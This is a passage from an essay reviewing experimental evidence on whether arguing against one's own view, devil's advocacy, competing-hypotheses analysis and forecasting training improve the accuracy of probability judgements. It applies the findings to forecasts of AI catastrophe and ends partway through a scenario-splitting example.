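Before each debate, the researchers asked debaters how likely it was that certain facts, which would help one side, were true. For a motion about freedom of movement in the European Union, debaters estimated the probability that over 35% of Britons in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area did their country more harm than good. Before they knew the motions, both sides had given the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters assigned to argue for a motion gave facts that supported it a probability 7.2 percentage points higher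 than debaters assigned to argue against it did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that teams arguing for the motion in other rooms would win.

Hearing the other side for an hour didn't clearly reduce this effect. After the debate, the gap in beliefs about facts was 5.1 points and the gap in confidence was 7.9, but neither change from before the debate was distinguishable from chance. Debaters had been listening, since they could think of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side afterwards, up from 2.8. Schwardmann and colleagues found that part of the effect came from debaters preparing more arguments for their own side and then not allowing for this imbalance when they judged the case.

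Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The gap in beliefs about facts was about 4 points among more experienced debaters and 10 among less experienced ones. But the more experienced debaters' confidence in their side shifted just as much.

These effects are about a fifth of the average size in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this may be because journals prefer striking results and laboratory researchers choose topics on which people are easy to sway. The gap also varied a lot between motions. The motion on using private military companies against terrorism produced a gap more than three times the average for beliefs about facts.

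### What the person is trying to win

Wanting to win may explain why arguing for a position persuades people in some experiments, while exposure to the other side has so little effect in others. A debater has a reason to make the assigned case as strong as possible, and an audience to judge it. Someone who privately argues against their own AI risk forecast has no such reason, and if they have defended the forecast in public, they may want the opposing argument to fail.

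Before a debate, debaters whose politics matched the motion gave facts that supported it a probability 4.6 points higher than other debaters did. Afterwards, the gap was 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest it shrank because many debaters had to argue against their own politics, so the debate didn't keep reinforcing their political views as it did their assigned ones. This comparison is less reliable than the one between randomly assigned sides, because the questions before and after the debate were different and there was no group that didn't debate.

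If the explanation is right, a forecaster who wants the exercise to have an effect should really try to win the argument for the other side, perhaps in front of colleagues who score the attempt. Listing a few objections and then answering them is closer to defending your own view. In Greenwald's experiment, students who expected to defend their own view judged the arguments least evenly.

### Persuaded and wrong

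An exercise can change people's minds without making their beliefs more accurate. The debaters' beliefs moved towards whichever side the organisers had randomly assigned them, and a random assignment isn't evidence about whether a fact is true.

Schwardmann and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of the damage. They rewarded accuracy with a chance of winning a prize that, averaged over questions, equals one minus the Brier score. In the two online competitions, the debaters' average chance of winning was 0.656 with the small prize and 0.653 with the large one. That means Brier scores of 0.344 and 0.347. The adjudicators, who answered the same questions but had no side to argue, had a chance of 0.693, or a score of 0.307. (Everybody would have done better by saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25.)

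Schwardmann and colleagues attribute this difference to self-persuasion, but the adjudicators weren't a random group of debaters and may have known more. The size of the shift also suggests that self-persuasion had a much smaller effect. The online debaters on opposite sides were 7.8 points apart, so each side was about 3.9 points from the middle. If everyone's belief moves 3.9 points in a random direction, the average Brier score gets worse by 0.039 squared, or 0.0015. The typical shift would have to be about 19 points to explain the whole difference of 0.037. Shifts varied between motions, so the true effect is probably above 0.0015, but self-persuasion is unlikely to account for most of the difference.

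A forecaster who always argues against their own number isn't moving in a random direction, but they can't tell from how persuaded they feel whether the move is an improvement. Applying a shift of about 4 points directly to AI risk forecasts would also be a mistake, because it comes from a range of factual questions. Adding it to a sceptic's 0.12% would multiply the forecast by more than 30.

Because the shift is predictable, people can try to correct for it. Adjudicators asked by Schwardmann and colleagues to guess the gap in debaters' beliefs about facts said 10.5 points on average, not far above the actual 7.8. If a forecaster argues in both directions on separate occasions and tries equally hard each time, the effects of advocacy should roughly cancel out. The two occasions should be well apart, because on the second day of the online competitions the gap in debaters' beliefs about facts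 was still about 80% as large as it had been straight after the debates.

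## Does a devil's advocate improve the judgement of a group?

A group can assign someone to argue against its members' views instead of relying on them to argue against themselves. For centuries the Catholic Church appointed a "devil's advocate" to argue against making a candidate a saint. Most of the early experiments on this come from business schools, where researchers wanted to know whether companies would make better plans if somebody had to object to them.

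### How the experiments work

Suppose four people are working on a forecast that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. They assume that companies will notice dangerous behaviour in time to stop it. In devil's advocacy, two of them write down the forecast and its assumptions, and the other two look for everything wrong with it, without offering their own estimate. The first pair then revises the forecast, and the two pairs repeat the criticism and revision until all four can accept it.

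In dialectical inquiry, the second pair starts from the opposite assumption, that companies won't notice in time, and builds its own complete forecast, which might be 40%. The pairs then debate, decide which assumptions to keep, and write a joint forecast. This is more work, but it gives the group a second number to average with the first.

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus, in which a group talks until it agrees. They gave groups of students a business case and had judges rate each group's recommendations and assumptions. Both methods scored higher than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But people in the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together.

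Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, tested the methods on middle managers. They found no difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, and managers were again less willing to accept decisions reached through conflict.

In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) argue that conflict helps a group make better use of what each member can do. Groups using either conflict-based method wrote better recommendations than their average member did alone, but consensus groups didn't.

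For forecasters this is an easy standard to meet, because a simple average of the members' numbers never has a worse Brier score than the average member. Say three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, 20% and 35%, which averages to 20%. If there is no catastrophe, their scores average 0.055, and the 20% forecast scores 0.04. If there is one, the figures are 0.655 and 0.64. Averaging improves the score by 0.015 either way, without any arguing. Nobody can average three business plans like this, so the business experiments can't show whether a devil's advocate would beat averaging.

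### Ratings and right answers

Judges' ratings are also a weak guide to accuracy. A group that has spent an hour on objections will probably write a plan that deals with more of them, and judges may rate it higher even if it would not make more money.

In other experiments, participants predicted a figure from several clues, usually after reading an expert's advice, and researchers compared their predictions with the true figure. Some participants also read a devil's advocate's criticism of the advice, or a rival report based on opposite assumptions. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research found both methods better than expert advice alone.

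In 1990 Charles Schwenk statistically combined the results of many experiments on the two methods in a meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't.

That is the best evidence for devil's advocates, but the comparison favours them. When researchers write both the advice and the criticism, the benefit of the criticism depends partly on how bad they made the advice. Schweiger and Finger (1984) also found signs that the order in which people saw the material affected the results. They described earlier findings as equivocal and had serious doubts about how researchers had set up the two methods. If people are swayed mostly by what they read last, an experiment that always puts the criticism last will make the criticism look more useful than it is.

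### A critic who means it

All these advocates were playing a part. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment on whether that matters. Each participant discussed a compensation case with what seemed to be other people, but the researchers had written the others' arguments in advance. Two of the others agreed with her that the compensation should be low. In some versions a third, B, argued for high compensation, either because B believed in it or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases.

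Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their existing view, which Nemeth calls cognitive bolstering. Those who had faced a sincere opponent thought more in new directions. Since the arguments were the same, the difference must have come from what participants believed about the person making them.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers followed this up in 2001 by measuring the number and quality of the solutions people produced. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real view was unknown. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, even the advocate who agreed with the assigned position.

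Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that you can't really argue with somebody who is pretending. That seems plausible, since a person playing a part has no reason to change their mind, however good your answer is. But these experiments measured thoughts and solutions, and having lots of new thoughts about a forecast doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

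In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied which information groups choose to read. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups the members had already chosen the same option, and in others they disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The groups that agreed preferred information that supported their choice. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

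This is closer to what a forecaster needs, because someone who reads only one side's evidence is likely to misjudge how strong the case is. But people who really disagree may also know different things, so sincerity may not explain the whole difference. Nemeth's first experiment avoided this problem by keeping the arguments identical.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, tested real disagreement on a task with a right answer. Each of 135 three-person groups had to choose the best of four job candidates. No member had enough information to identify the best one, but the group could by combining what its members knew. Groups whose members all started out preferring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that started out divided did better, even when nobody had initially preferred the right candidate. So even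 a dissenter who is wrong can help, by getting people to share what they know.

### Playing both parts

Somebody who plays devil's advocate against their own AI risk forecast knows that the advocate doesn't believe the case, like Nemeth's participants who knew that the advocate privately disagreed with the assigned position. Going by her results, they may think of more reasons to keep the forecast they started with. They also can't benefit in the way the divided hiring groups did, because nobody else is there to tell them something they don't know.

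The comparison isn't exact, because Nemeth measured the effect on people listening to the advocate, and someone arguing with themselves is both the advocate and the listener. Debaters often come to believe the side they have to argue, so people who argue against their own forecast could persuade themselves even if they wouldn't persuade anyone else.

Some forecasters are also more sincere than others when they argue the other side. A forecaster who says 20% as a compromise, after wavering between 5% and 35% for years, can argue for 5% and partly believe it, while one who has never seriously doubted their 20% can't. If sincerity matters, overconfident forecasters, who most need the exercise, will benefit least from it.

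It is usually easy to find a sincere opponent on AI risk. A forecaster at 20% who asks a sceptic what they think will hear arguments the sceptic believes, and can find out which replies change the sceptic's mind. (A language model is easier to get hold of, but it would be another role-player.)

### How intelligence analysts test rival explanations

Intelligence agencies have officially adopted methods like these. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a 2004 American law required analysts to use "structured analytic techniques", set procedures for checking their reasoning. The US government's 2009 handbook includes devil's advocacy and analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer of the CIA designed ACH to stop analysts favouring the explanation they already believe. An analyst can use ACH alone, so it resembles a solitary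 forecaster's work more closely than a group debate does.

Suppose an AI company has postponed a new model, and an analyst wants to know why. The analyst lists the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

| Evidence | The model failed a safety test | The company ran out of chips |
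|---|---|---|
| The company suddenly stopped customer trials | +2 | 0 |
| It hired outside safety experts the next day | +2 | 0 |
| Its chief executive says the model is safe | −1 | 0 |
| **Total of the negative ratings only** | **−1** | **0** |

The analyst discards evidence that doesn't distinguish between the explanations, adds up only the negative ratings, and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it. Here that is the chip shortage, even though nothing supports it, because the chief executive made a statement typical of chief executives. Adding up all the ratings would give the failed safety test +3 and the chip shortage 0.

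Counting only the evidence against an explanation makes sense when one observation can refute it, as a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But one observation can rarely refute an explanation of a particular event. ACH also gives no guidance on how likely each explanation was to begin with, and its table has no place for that information. If chip shortages cause nine delays out of ten, the analyst should take that into account.

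After choosing a conclusion, the analyst checks whether it depends on a few pieces of evidence and lists future events that would support or undermine it. Both steps seem useful for any forecast.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. They randomly chose half to take their usual half-day of ACH training before the task and use the method on it. The others trained afterwards and could approach the task however they liked.

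The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man (such as the languages he spoke), and the share of each tribe that fitted each fact. The researchers calculated the right answers using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, and treated the facts as independent.

| Tribe | Share of the population | Probability after all 12 clues |
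|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH correctly picked Conda as the most likely tribe, as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer. Random guessing would have produced about six correct answers in either group.

ACH did change how people worked. Of the 25 people using it, 20 considered how well each clue told the tribes apart, compared with 8 of the 25 others. But only 3 used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the others. Nine of those using ACH reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table. This didn't happen to any of the 16 people in the other group whose working Dhami and colleagues could check.

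Most analysts also didn't follow the method. Only five of the 25 counted just the evidence against each tribe, as ACH requires, while 19 counted evidence on both sides, which is more sensible. So the experiment tests the effect of training people in ACH, but not how well ACH would work if they followed every step. An agency deciding whether to pay for the training probably cares more about what the training achieves in practice.

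Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami had already analysed the same 50 people's probabilities in 2018, so the two papers describe one experiment and shouldn't count as two failures. The ACH group's probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the other group's by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by 33.

The man had to belong to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to 177% for analysts using ACH and 154% for the others. That difference could also be due to chance, but both averages were clearly above 100%. Judging each tribe separately seems to have led people to find reasons to believe in each one.

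The one clear benefit of ACH was that analysts who used it were much better at rating how useful each clue was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the clues' real usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other analysts. But people who rated the clues well were hardly more accurate about the tribes if they used ACH, whereas in the other group they were more accurate. ACH seems to have helped people recognise good evidence but not turn it into a probability.

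The tribe task gave exact figures for everything, which real analysts rarely have. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 Canadian graduates a more realistic task. They judged six criminal cases using evidence that included words like "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. Again, the probabilities given by people using ACH were no more consistent with one another than those given by people using no set method. The cases had no right answers, so the experiment couldn't test accuracy.

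Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which people gave probabilities before and after using ACH. The averages of several people's probabilities were more accurate before they used ACH. Mandel worked on all of these experiments, but Whitesmith (2019) separately found that ACH didn't reduce people's tendency to favour their existing view. The tests give no good reason to expect ACH to make a probability more accurate, though the evidence that it does harm is weaker.

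### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Simple arithmetic did more for the analysts' accuracy than ACH. If somebody gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%. Subtracting five points from each brings it to 100% with the smallest overall change. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami corrected all 50 analysts' probabilities on this principle, and the average error fell from 23 points to 15. Dividing each analyst's probabilities by their total instead gave an error of 13 points. Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers reduced the error to 9 points, and averaging the answers of just three analysts gave most of that benefit.

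These gains are less impressive than they look. Guessing 25% for each tribe would have given an error of 13.5 points, which is better than the typical analyst managed even after the first correction. Using the population shares and ignoring all 12 clues would have given an error of 9.5 points, almost matching the corrected average of 50 professionals. The arithmetic helped largely by making wild answers less wild, and averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount.

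But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes from most to least likely, which it can't do for random numbers. So as a group, the analysts knew something about the answer.

An AI risk forecaster can try the same check by giving each of several possible futures a probability and seeing whether the total is 100%. The check is unlikely to help someone who considers only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". When the analysts judged two possibilities, whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their probabilities added up to about 95% with ACH and 98% without.

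But AI catastrophe has no reference class, so a forecaster has no equivalent of the population shares, which would have helped the analysts most.

### Bosses and pressure

Defenders of these methods can reply that the experiments leave out the problem the methods are supposed to solve. In an agency or company, a junior analyst may think the boss is wrong and keep quiet. Someone whose official job is to object can disagree without looking disloyal. Strangers in a laboratory have no boss, so a devil's advocate may be valuable at work even if it adds little in an experiment.

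In *Improving deliberation*, Collins describes the research on devil's advocates as mixed, says any benefit depends heavily on context, and notes that less of the research has been done inside organisations. Ellerman (2025) argues in *Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations* that official opposition, as in courts and parliaments, can also prevent abuses of power. That could justify having a devil's advocate even if it didn't improve forecasts.

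In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson defends structured methods by pointing to real failures, and suggests that too little structure may explain why analysts didn't foresee the fall of Kabul to the Taliban in 2021. But nobody knows what those analysts would have predicted if they had used a structured method. Agencies could test whether the methods help by comparing teams that use them with teams that don't. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce report that American agencies don't systematically evaluate these methods, and suggest controlled experiments under conditions like those in the agencies.

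Dhami and colleagues answer a related objection, that real intelligence problems are messier than their tribe task. They see no reason why a method that doesn't help with a neat problem should help with a messy one. This answers the point about messiness well, but it doesn't address hierarchy, because their analysts worked alone and had nobody to contradict.

Somebody revising their own AI risk forecast alone doesn't have a boss present either, so this defence mostly doesn't apply to them. It applies better to a team at an AI company, where a junior researcher who privately thinks the risk is 30% may not want to say so to a manager who has just said 2%.

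## Do forecasters who weigh both sides score better on real events?

Political forecasting offers a better test than quizzes or business cases, because researchers can score people's probabilities against what happened. In the best-known early study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professionals in 1988 for the probabilities of events up to five years away, such as a nonviolent end to apartheid in South Africa or a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that these experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, or even chance.

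A small group of forecasters did somewhat better. Tetlock called them foxes, after a fable in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Foxes mixed ideas from several theories and were less overconfident than hedgehogs, who explained politics with one favourite theory. *Book Review* (2016), an essay on Tetlock's work, describes the successful group as doing only "a little better than chance".

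Foxes don't necessarily argue against their own forecasts. An analyst can combine several theories into one forecast without asking why it might be wrong. And because Tetlock compared people who already thought in different ways, his study can't show whether telling a hedgehog to think like a fox would improve their forecasts.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues later asked 743 forecasters whether they saw themselves as foxes or hedgehogs. Self-described hedgehogs made slightly worse forecasts, but the correlation with error was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in error between forecasters. The correlation may be this weak because people are bad at judging their own thinking style.

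### A 45-minute course

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament between five university groups. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped run, won the tournament. It asked thousands of volunteers questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average.

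In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe how, in its first year, the project randomly assigned volunteers to one of two training courses or to no training. The courses took about 45 minutes. The probability course taught people to start from a reference class, which the project called a comparison class, and check how often the event had happened in it. It also taught them to average estimates from different sources, and covered the dangers of overconfidence and of favouring evidence for what they already believed. The scenario course taught people to imagine more possible futures, challenge their assumptions, and consider the best and worst cases.

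The table gives average Brier scores for people who worked alone. The project used a 0-to-2 scale, so scores on yes-or-no questions are twice what they would be on the 0-to-1 version. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.5 on the project's scale.

| Tournament year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenario course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
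| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The difference was statistically significant every year, which is impressive for such a short course. This is much better evidence than a few hundred students' guesses about dates.

Trained forecasters were still more accurate than untrained ones at the end of each tournament, which lasted about nine months. But the project ran the course at the start of each year and let people reread it at any time, so we don't know whether the effect of a single session would last for years. Untrained people who came back for another year were no more accurate than untrained newcomers.

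Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and discrimination, so it didn't only make people humbler.

Trained forecasters could still score badly on a single event. One question in September 2011 asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. Steady forecasts of about 15% and 19% would produce those scores. Neither forecast was necessarily a mistake, because events with a 15% chance sometimes happen.

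### Which part of the course worked?

The project was trying to win, so it taught everything that might help. It didn't test each piece of advice separately, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists training as only one of four reasons for the project's victory, alongside teamwork, picking out the best forecasters and better ways of combining forecasts.

The scenario course comes closest to a test of arguing against yourself. It trained people to question their views and assumptions, without lessons on comparison classes or averaging. Among people who worked alone, it helped about as much as the probability course. When Mellers and colleagues also counted people who worked in teams or could see others' forecasts, the probability course did slightly better, but the scenario course still beat no training.

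This is probably the best evidence from the tournament for questioning your own forecast. But the scenario course also taught people to use decision trees, to make their probabilities add up to 100% and to avoid predicting too much change. Predicting less change could improve scores without any self-criticism if most questions ended with nothing happening. The project merged the two courses after the first year, so data from later years can't separate their effects.

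The untrained group also took no substitute course, so some of the gain could come from trained forecasters taking the task more seriously. Trained forecasters working alone revised their answers more often than untrained ones in all four years. Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how often people revised in the first two years and still found a benefit from training, so extra revisions don't explain all of the gain.

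By the fourth year the course had ten guidelines, and trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which they had used. The project's researchers compared the ticks on 6,714 explanations with the accuracy of the forecasts. Forecasts that used comparison classes were more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 on a scale adjusted for question difficulty, compared with 0.42 for all explanations with a tick. Those that used "other perspectives" were less accurate, with an average error of 0.63.

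That result may be only weak evidence against weighing both sides. Forecasts also did badly when people had ticked the box for reviewing past mistakes, probably because people review their mistakes after making some. Similarly, people may have looked for other perspectives mainly when they were stuck. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) also describes the guideline as catching blind spots that upset expectations, such as revolutions and new technologies, which isn't quite the same as considering opposing arguments.

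The ticks weren't a very good record of what forecasters did, either. Karvetski and colleagues built a program to detect comparison classes in the forecasters' explanations. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.29 with the ticks, and they predicted accuracy much better, with a correlation of 0.33 compared with 0.15 for the ticks.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving one random group of political forecasters only the advice to look for opposing reasons. The closest study using real events is the one on American trial lawyers, who were just as confident on average after thinking of reasons they might lose. In *The use of alternative reasons in probabilistic judgment*, Baron and Gürçay-Morris developed a short online course on finding alternative reasons, but they tested it on almanac questions, so the results don't show whether it improves forecasts of real events.

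One obstacle is that the experiment would need many people. In 2012–13 the whole course improved scores by about 0.6 standard deviations. If looking for opposing reasons accounted for a quarter of that, an experiment would need about 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The project's comparison that year had about 200 people per group.

### What accurate forecasters write

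Karvetski and colleagues also used a program to score the explanations from 1 to 7 for dialectical complexity, the extent to which a writer grapples with competing views. A related score, elaborative complexity, rises when a writer gives more reasons for the same view. The researchers describe dialectical writing as having more "howevers" and elaborative writing as having more "moreovers".

Two answers about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019 illustrate how reasoning can differ in complexity. One forecaster wrote that North Korea had recently tested shorter-range missiles, wasn't afraid of anyone and would probably test again. The program gave this answer 1.5 for overall complexity. Another forecaster wrote that North Korea might launch a missile to get Donald Trump's attention, but that too much attention could cause trouble with China. This forecaster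 concluded that a launch was possible but not very likely, and the answer scored 4.

The researchers then compared each person's average scores with their accuracy. One dataset came from 485 people IARPA recruited online for a 2019 tournament, and the other from four years of the Good Judgment Project. A positive correlation means that people whose explanations had more of the feature tended to be more accurate.

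| Feature of the explanations | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Tentative words, such as "maybe" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

People who wrote two-sided explanations tended to make better forecasts in two large and fairly different groups. Dialectical complexity, which measures how much an explanation weighs opposing views, accounts for about 4% of the differences in accuracy in one group and 8% in the other. In the 2019 tournament, elaborative complexity, which measures how many reasons someone gives for their view, had a correlation of 0.11 with accuracy. This suggests that listing more reasons for your view is less useful than dealing with reasons against it. Frequent use of "maybe" isn't a reliable sign of accuracy.

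Longer explanations also tend to get higher complexity scores; in the 2019 data, the correlation was above 0.7. But length alone predicted accuracy significantly less well than dialectical complexity did in both groups, so the program was measuring more than how much forecasters wrote.

The Good Judgment Project's course probably didn't improve forecasts much by making people more two-sided. After allowing for length, training raised dialectical complexity by 0.04 points on the seven-point scale, about half as much as working in a team did. Karvetski and colleagues looked for features that distinguished trained people's explanations from untrained people's. Among people working alone, comparison classes were useful for this, but dialectical complexity dropped out of the model. Dialectical complexity did help to distinguish people in teams from people working alone, so teammates who disagree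 with you may do more than a course to make you consider both sides.

### Open-minded people

Psychologists have also tried to measure open-mindedness directly. Actively open-minded thinking means judging evidence without favouring what you already believe, and accepting that you could be wrong. The usual questionnaire asks how far people agree with statements about good thinking, such as statements about letting an opposing argument convince you. So it measures what people believe about thinking, which may differ from how they actually think.

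In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (2013), Haran, Ritov and Mellers had people estimate uncertain quantities in three studies, with varying control over how much information they could collect first. They measured open-mindedness, grit, enjoyment of thinking, and the tendency to hold out for the best option. Only open-mindedness predicted performance, and it did so because open-minded people collected more information. Someone who argues against their own forecast without looking anything up would miss that benefit.

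On quiz questions, Baron and Gürçay-Morris found in two of their three studies that people who scored higher for open-minded beliefs were less overconfident.

The link between weighing both sides and accuracy was weak in the Good Judgment Project. The table gives correlations between accuracy and features of the 743 forecasters in Mellers, Stone and colleagues' 2015 paper.

| Feature | Correlation with accuracy |
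|---|---|
| Revising forecasts more often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Spending longer on each question | 0.30 |
| Score on a pattern-recognition test | 0.23 |
| Knowledge of current affairs | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Taking the probability course | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |

Open-mindedness may matter more than this suggests, because nearly everybody claimed to be open-minded (the average score was 5.9 out of 7), which makes any effect harder to see. But after Mellers and colleagues controlled for intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork, open-mindedness no longer clearly predicted accuracy, though a more elaborate model did find a small link. In the project's analysis of people who worked alone, open-mindedness didn't clearly predict accuracy in any of the four years.

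### Would copying good forecasters help?

Even a strong correlation between weighing both sides and accuracy wouldn't prove that arguing against a forecast can improve it. Someone who knows a lot about North Korea can think of reasons on both sides, and also has a better idea of what the country will do. They might learn nothing new by writing the opposing case, and someone who knows little could just invent bad objections.

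Such hidden causes could easily produce correlations as large as the 0.20 and 0.28 that Karvetski and colleagues found. If some mix of ability, knowledge and effort had a correlation of 0.5 with writing two-sided explanations and also 0.5 with accuracy, it would produce a correlation of 0.25 between two-sided explanations and accuracy, even if weighing both sides had no effect on accuracy.

Reading other people's work could have a similar effect. Forecasters in the 2019 tournament could read one another's explanations and forecasts before writing their own. Someone who read widely would have had more arguments to mention and better forecasts to draw on.

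Forecasters can copy the style of good explanations without becoming more accurate, as an experiment in the project's fourth year showed. Researchers graded some forecasters, chosen at random, on how well their explanations followed the course's guidelines instead of on accuracy. Among trained people working alone, these forecasters wrote an average of 62 words per explanation, compared with 46 for those not graded this way, but were no more accurate. The same was true in teams. Using all the project's data, Karvetski and colleagues estimate that holding forecasters accountable for good explanations improved accuracy slightly, by less than half as much as training did.

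For a forecaster who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20%, the randomised results support taking a short course in probability, and they give some support to questioning one's assumptions as part of it. They don't show how far to move from 20% after thinking of a good objection. Of the course's ten guidelines, only the one on comparison classes was clearly linked to better accuracy when forecasters reported using it, and AI catastrophe has no comparison class.

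## Do the gains carry over to forecasts decades ahead?

The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, so its forecasters soon learned how they had done. A forecast for 2100 stays open for more than 70 years. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from Telling the Future, estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one. Someone could quickly answer 100 questions about the world 25 years from now, but would have to wait 25 years to learn anything from the answers.

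Old forecasts are of limited help in answering this question. Some are easy to check, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 (it had about 6.1 billion). But Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that looked into long-range forecasts from that period, found that many were too vague to judge.

Forecasters who argue the other side of a question about the distant future, such as one about 2090, can also invent scenarios more freely, because very little evidence can rule those scenarios out. For a question about next month's election, their scenarios would have to fit the polls.

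### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Carroll (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978) had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. Another 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just won the championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record didn't differ. In both experiments, explaining the imagined outcome had no additional effect.

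The students who had imagined Carter winning made better forecasts, but only because Carroll happened to have assigned them the candidate who won.

The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed studies of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people who explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. This changes which evidence they look for and how they judge it, and they neglect alternatives. In a much later paper, Tešić and Hahn still describe the effect of explanations on confidence as a consistent finding.

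The same effect may be why considering the opposite works. Someone who has picked a quiz answer has already spent time treating it as true, and considering the other answer makes them do the same for that one. Researchers can then check whether people's confidence is closer to their accuracy, but they can't do this for forecasts about 2100. A forecaster who puts the risk at 20% will probably finish lower after an hour imagining how AI might go well, and higher after an hour imagining disaster, whatever the real risk is.

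### More scenarios, more probability

In 1994 Koehler and Amos Tversky proposed support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Here *s*(A) is the support for A, meaning the strength of the evidence that its description brings to mind. Listing several ways A could happen brings more evidence to mind, so people give A a higher probability even though the event is the same.

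In one experiment, students estimated that natural causes account for 58% of American deaths. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. Splitting unnatural causes in the same way raised the total from 32% to 53%. More than 90% of American deaths are natural, so splitting made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the one for unnatural causes less accurate.

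Suppose a forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance and "no catastrophe" 80%, then splits both into scenarios and judges each one separately.

| Future | Judged probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems take control from people | 12% |
| Somebody uses AI to create a devastating pandemic | 10% |
| AI sets off a nuclear war that ends civilisation | 8% |
| AI progress stalls | 25% |
| Very capable AI stays under control | 45% |
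| AI causes serious accidents, but civilisation recovers | 30% |
| **Total** | **130%** |

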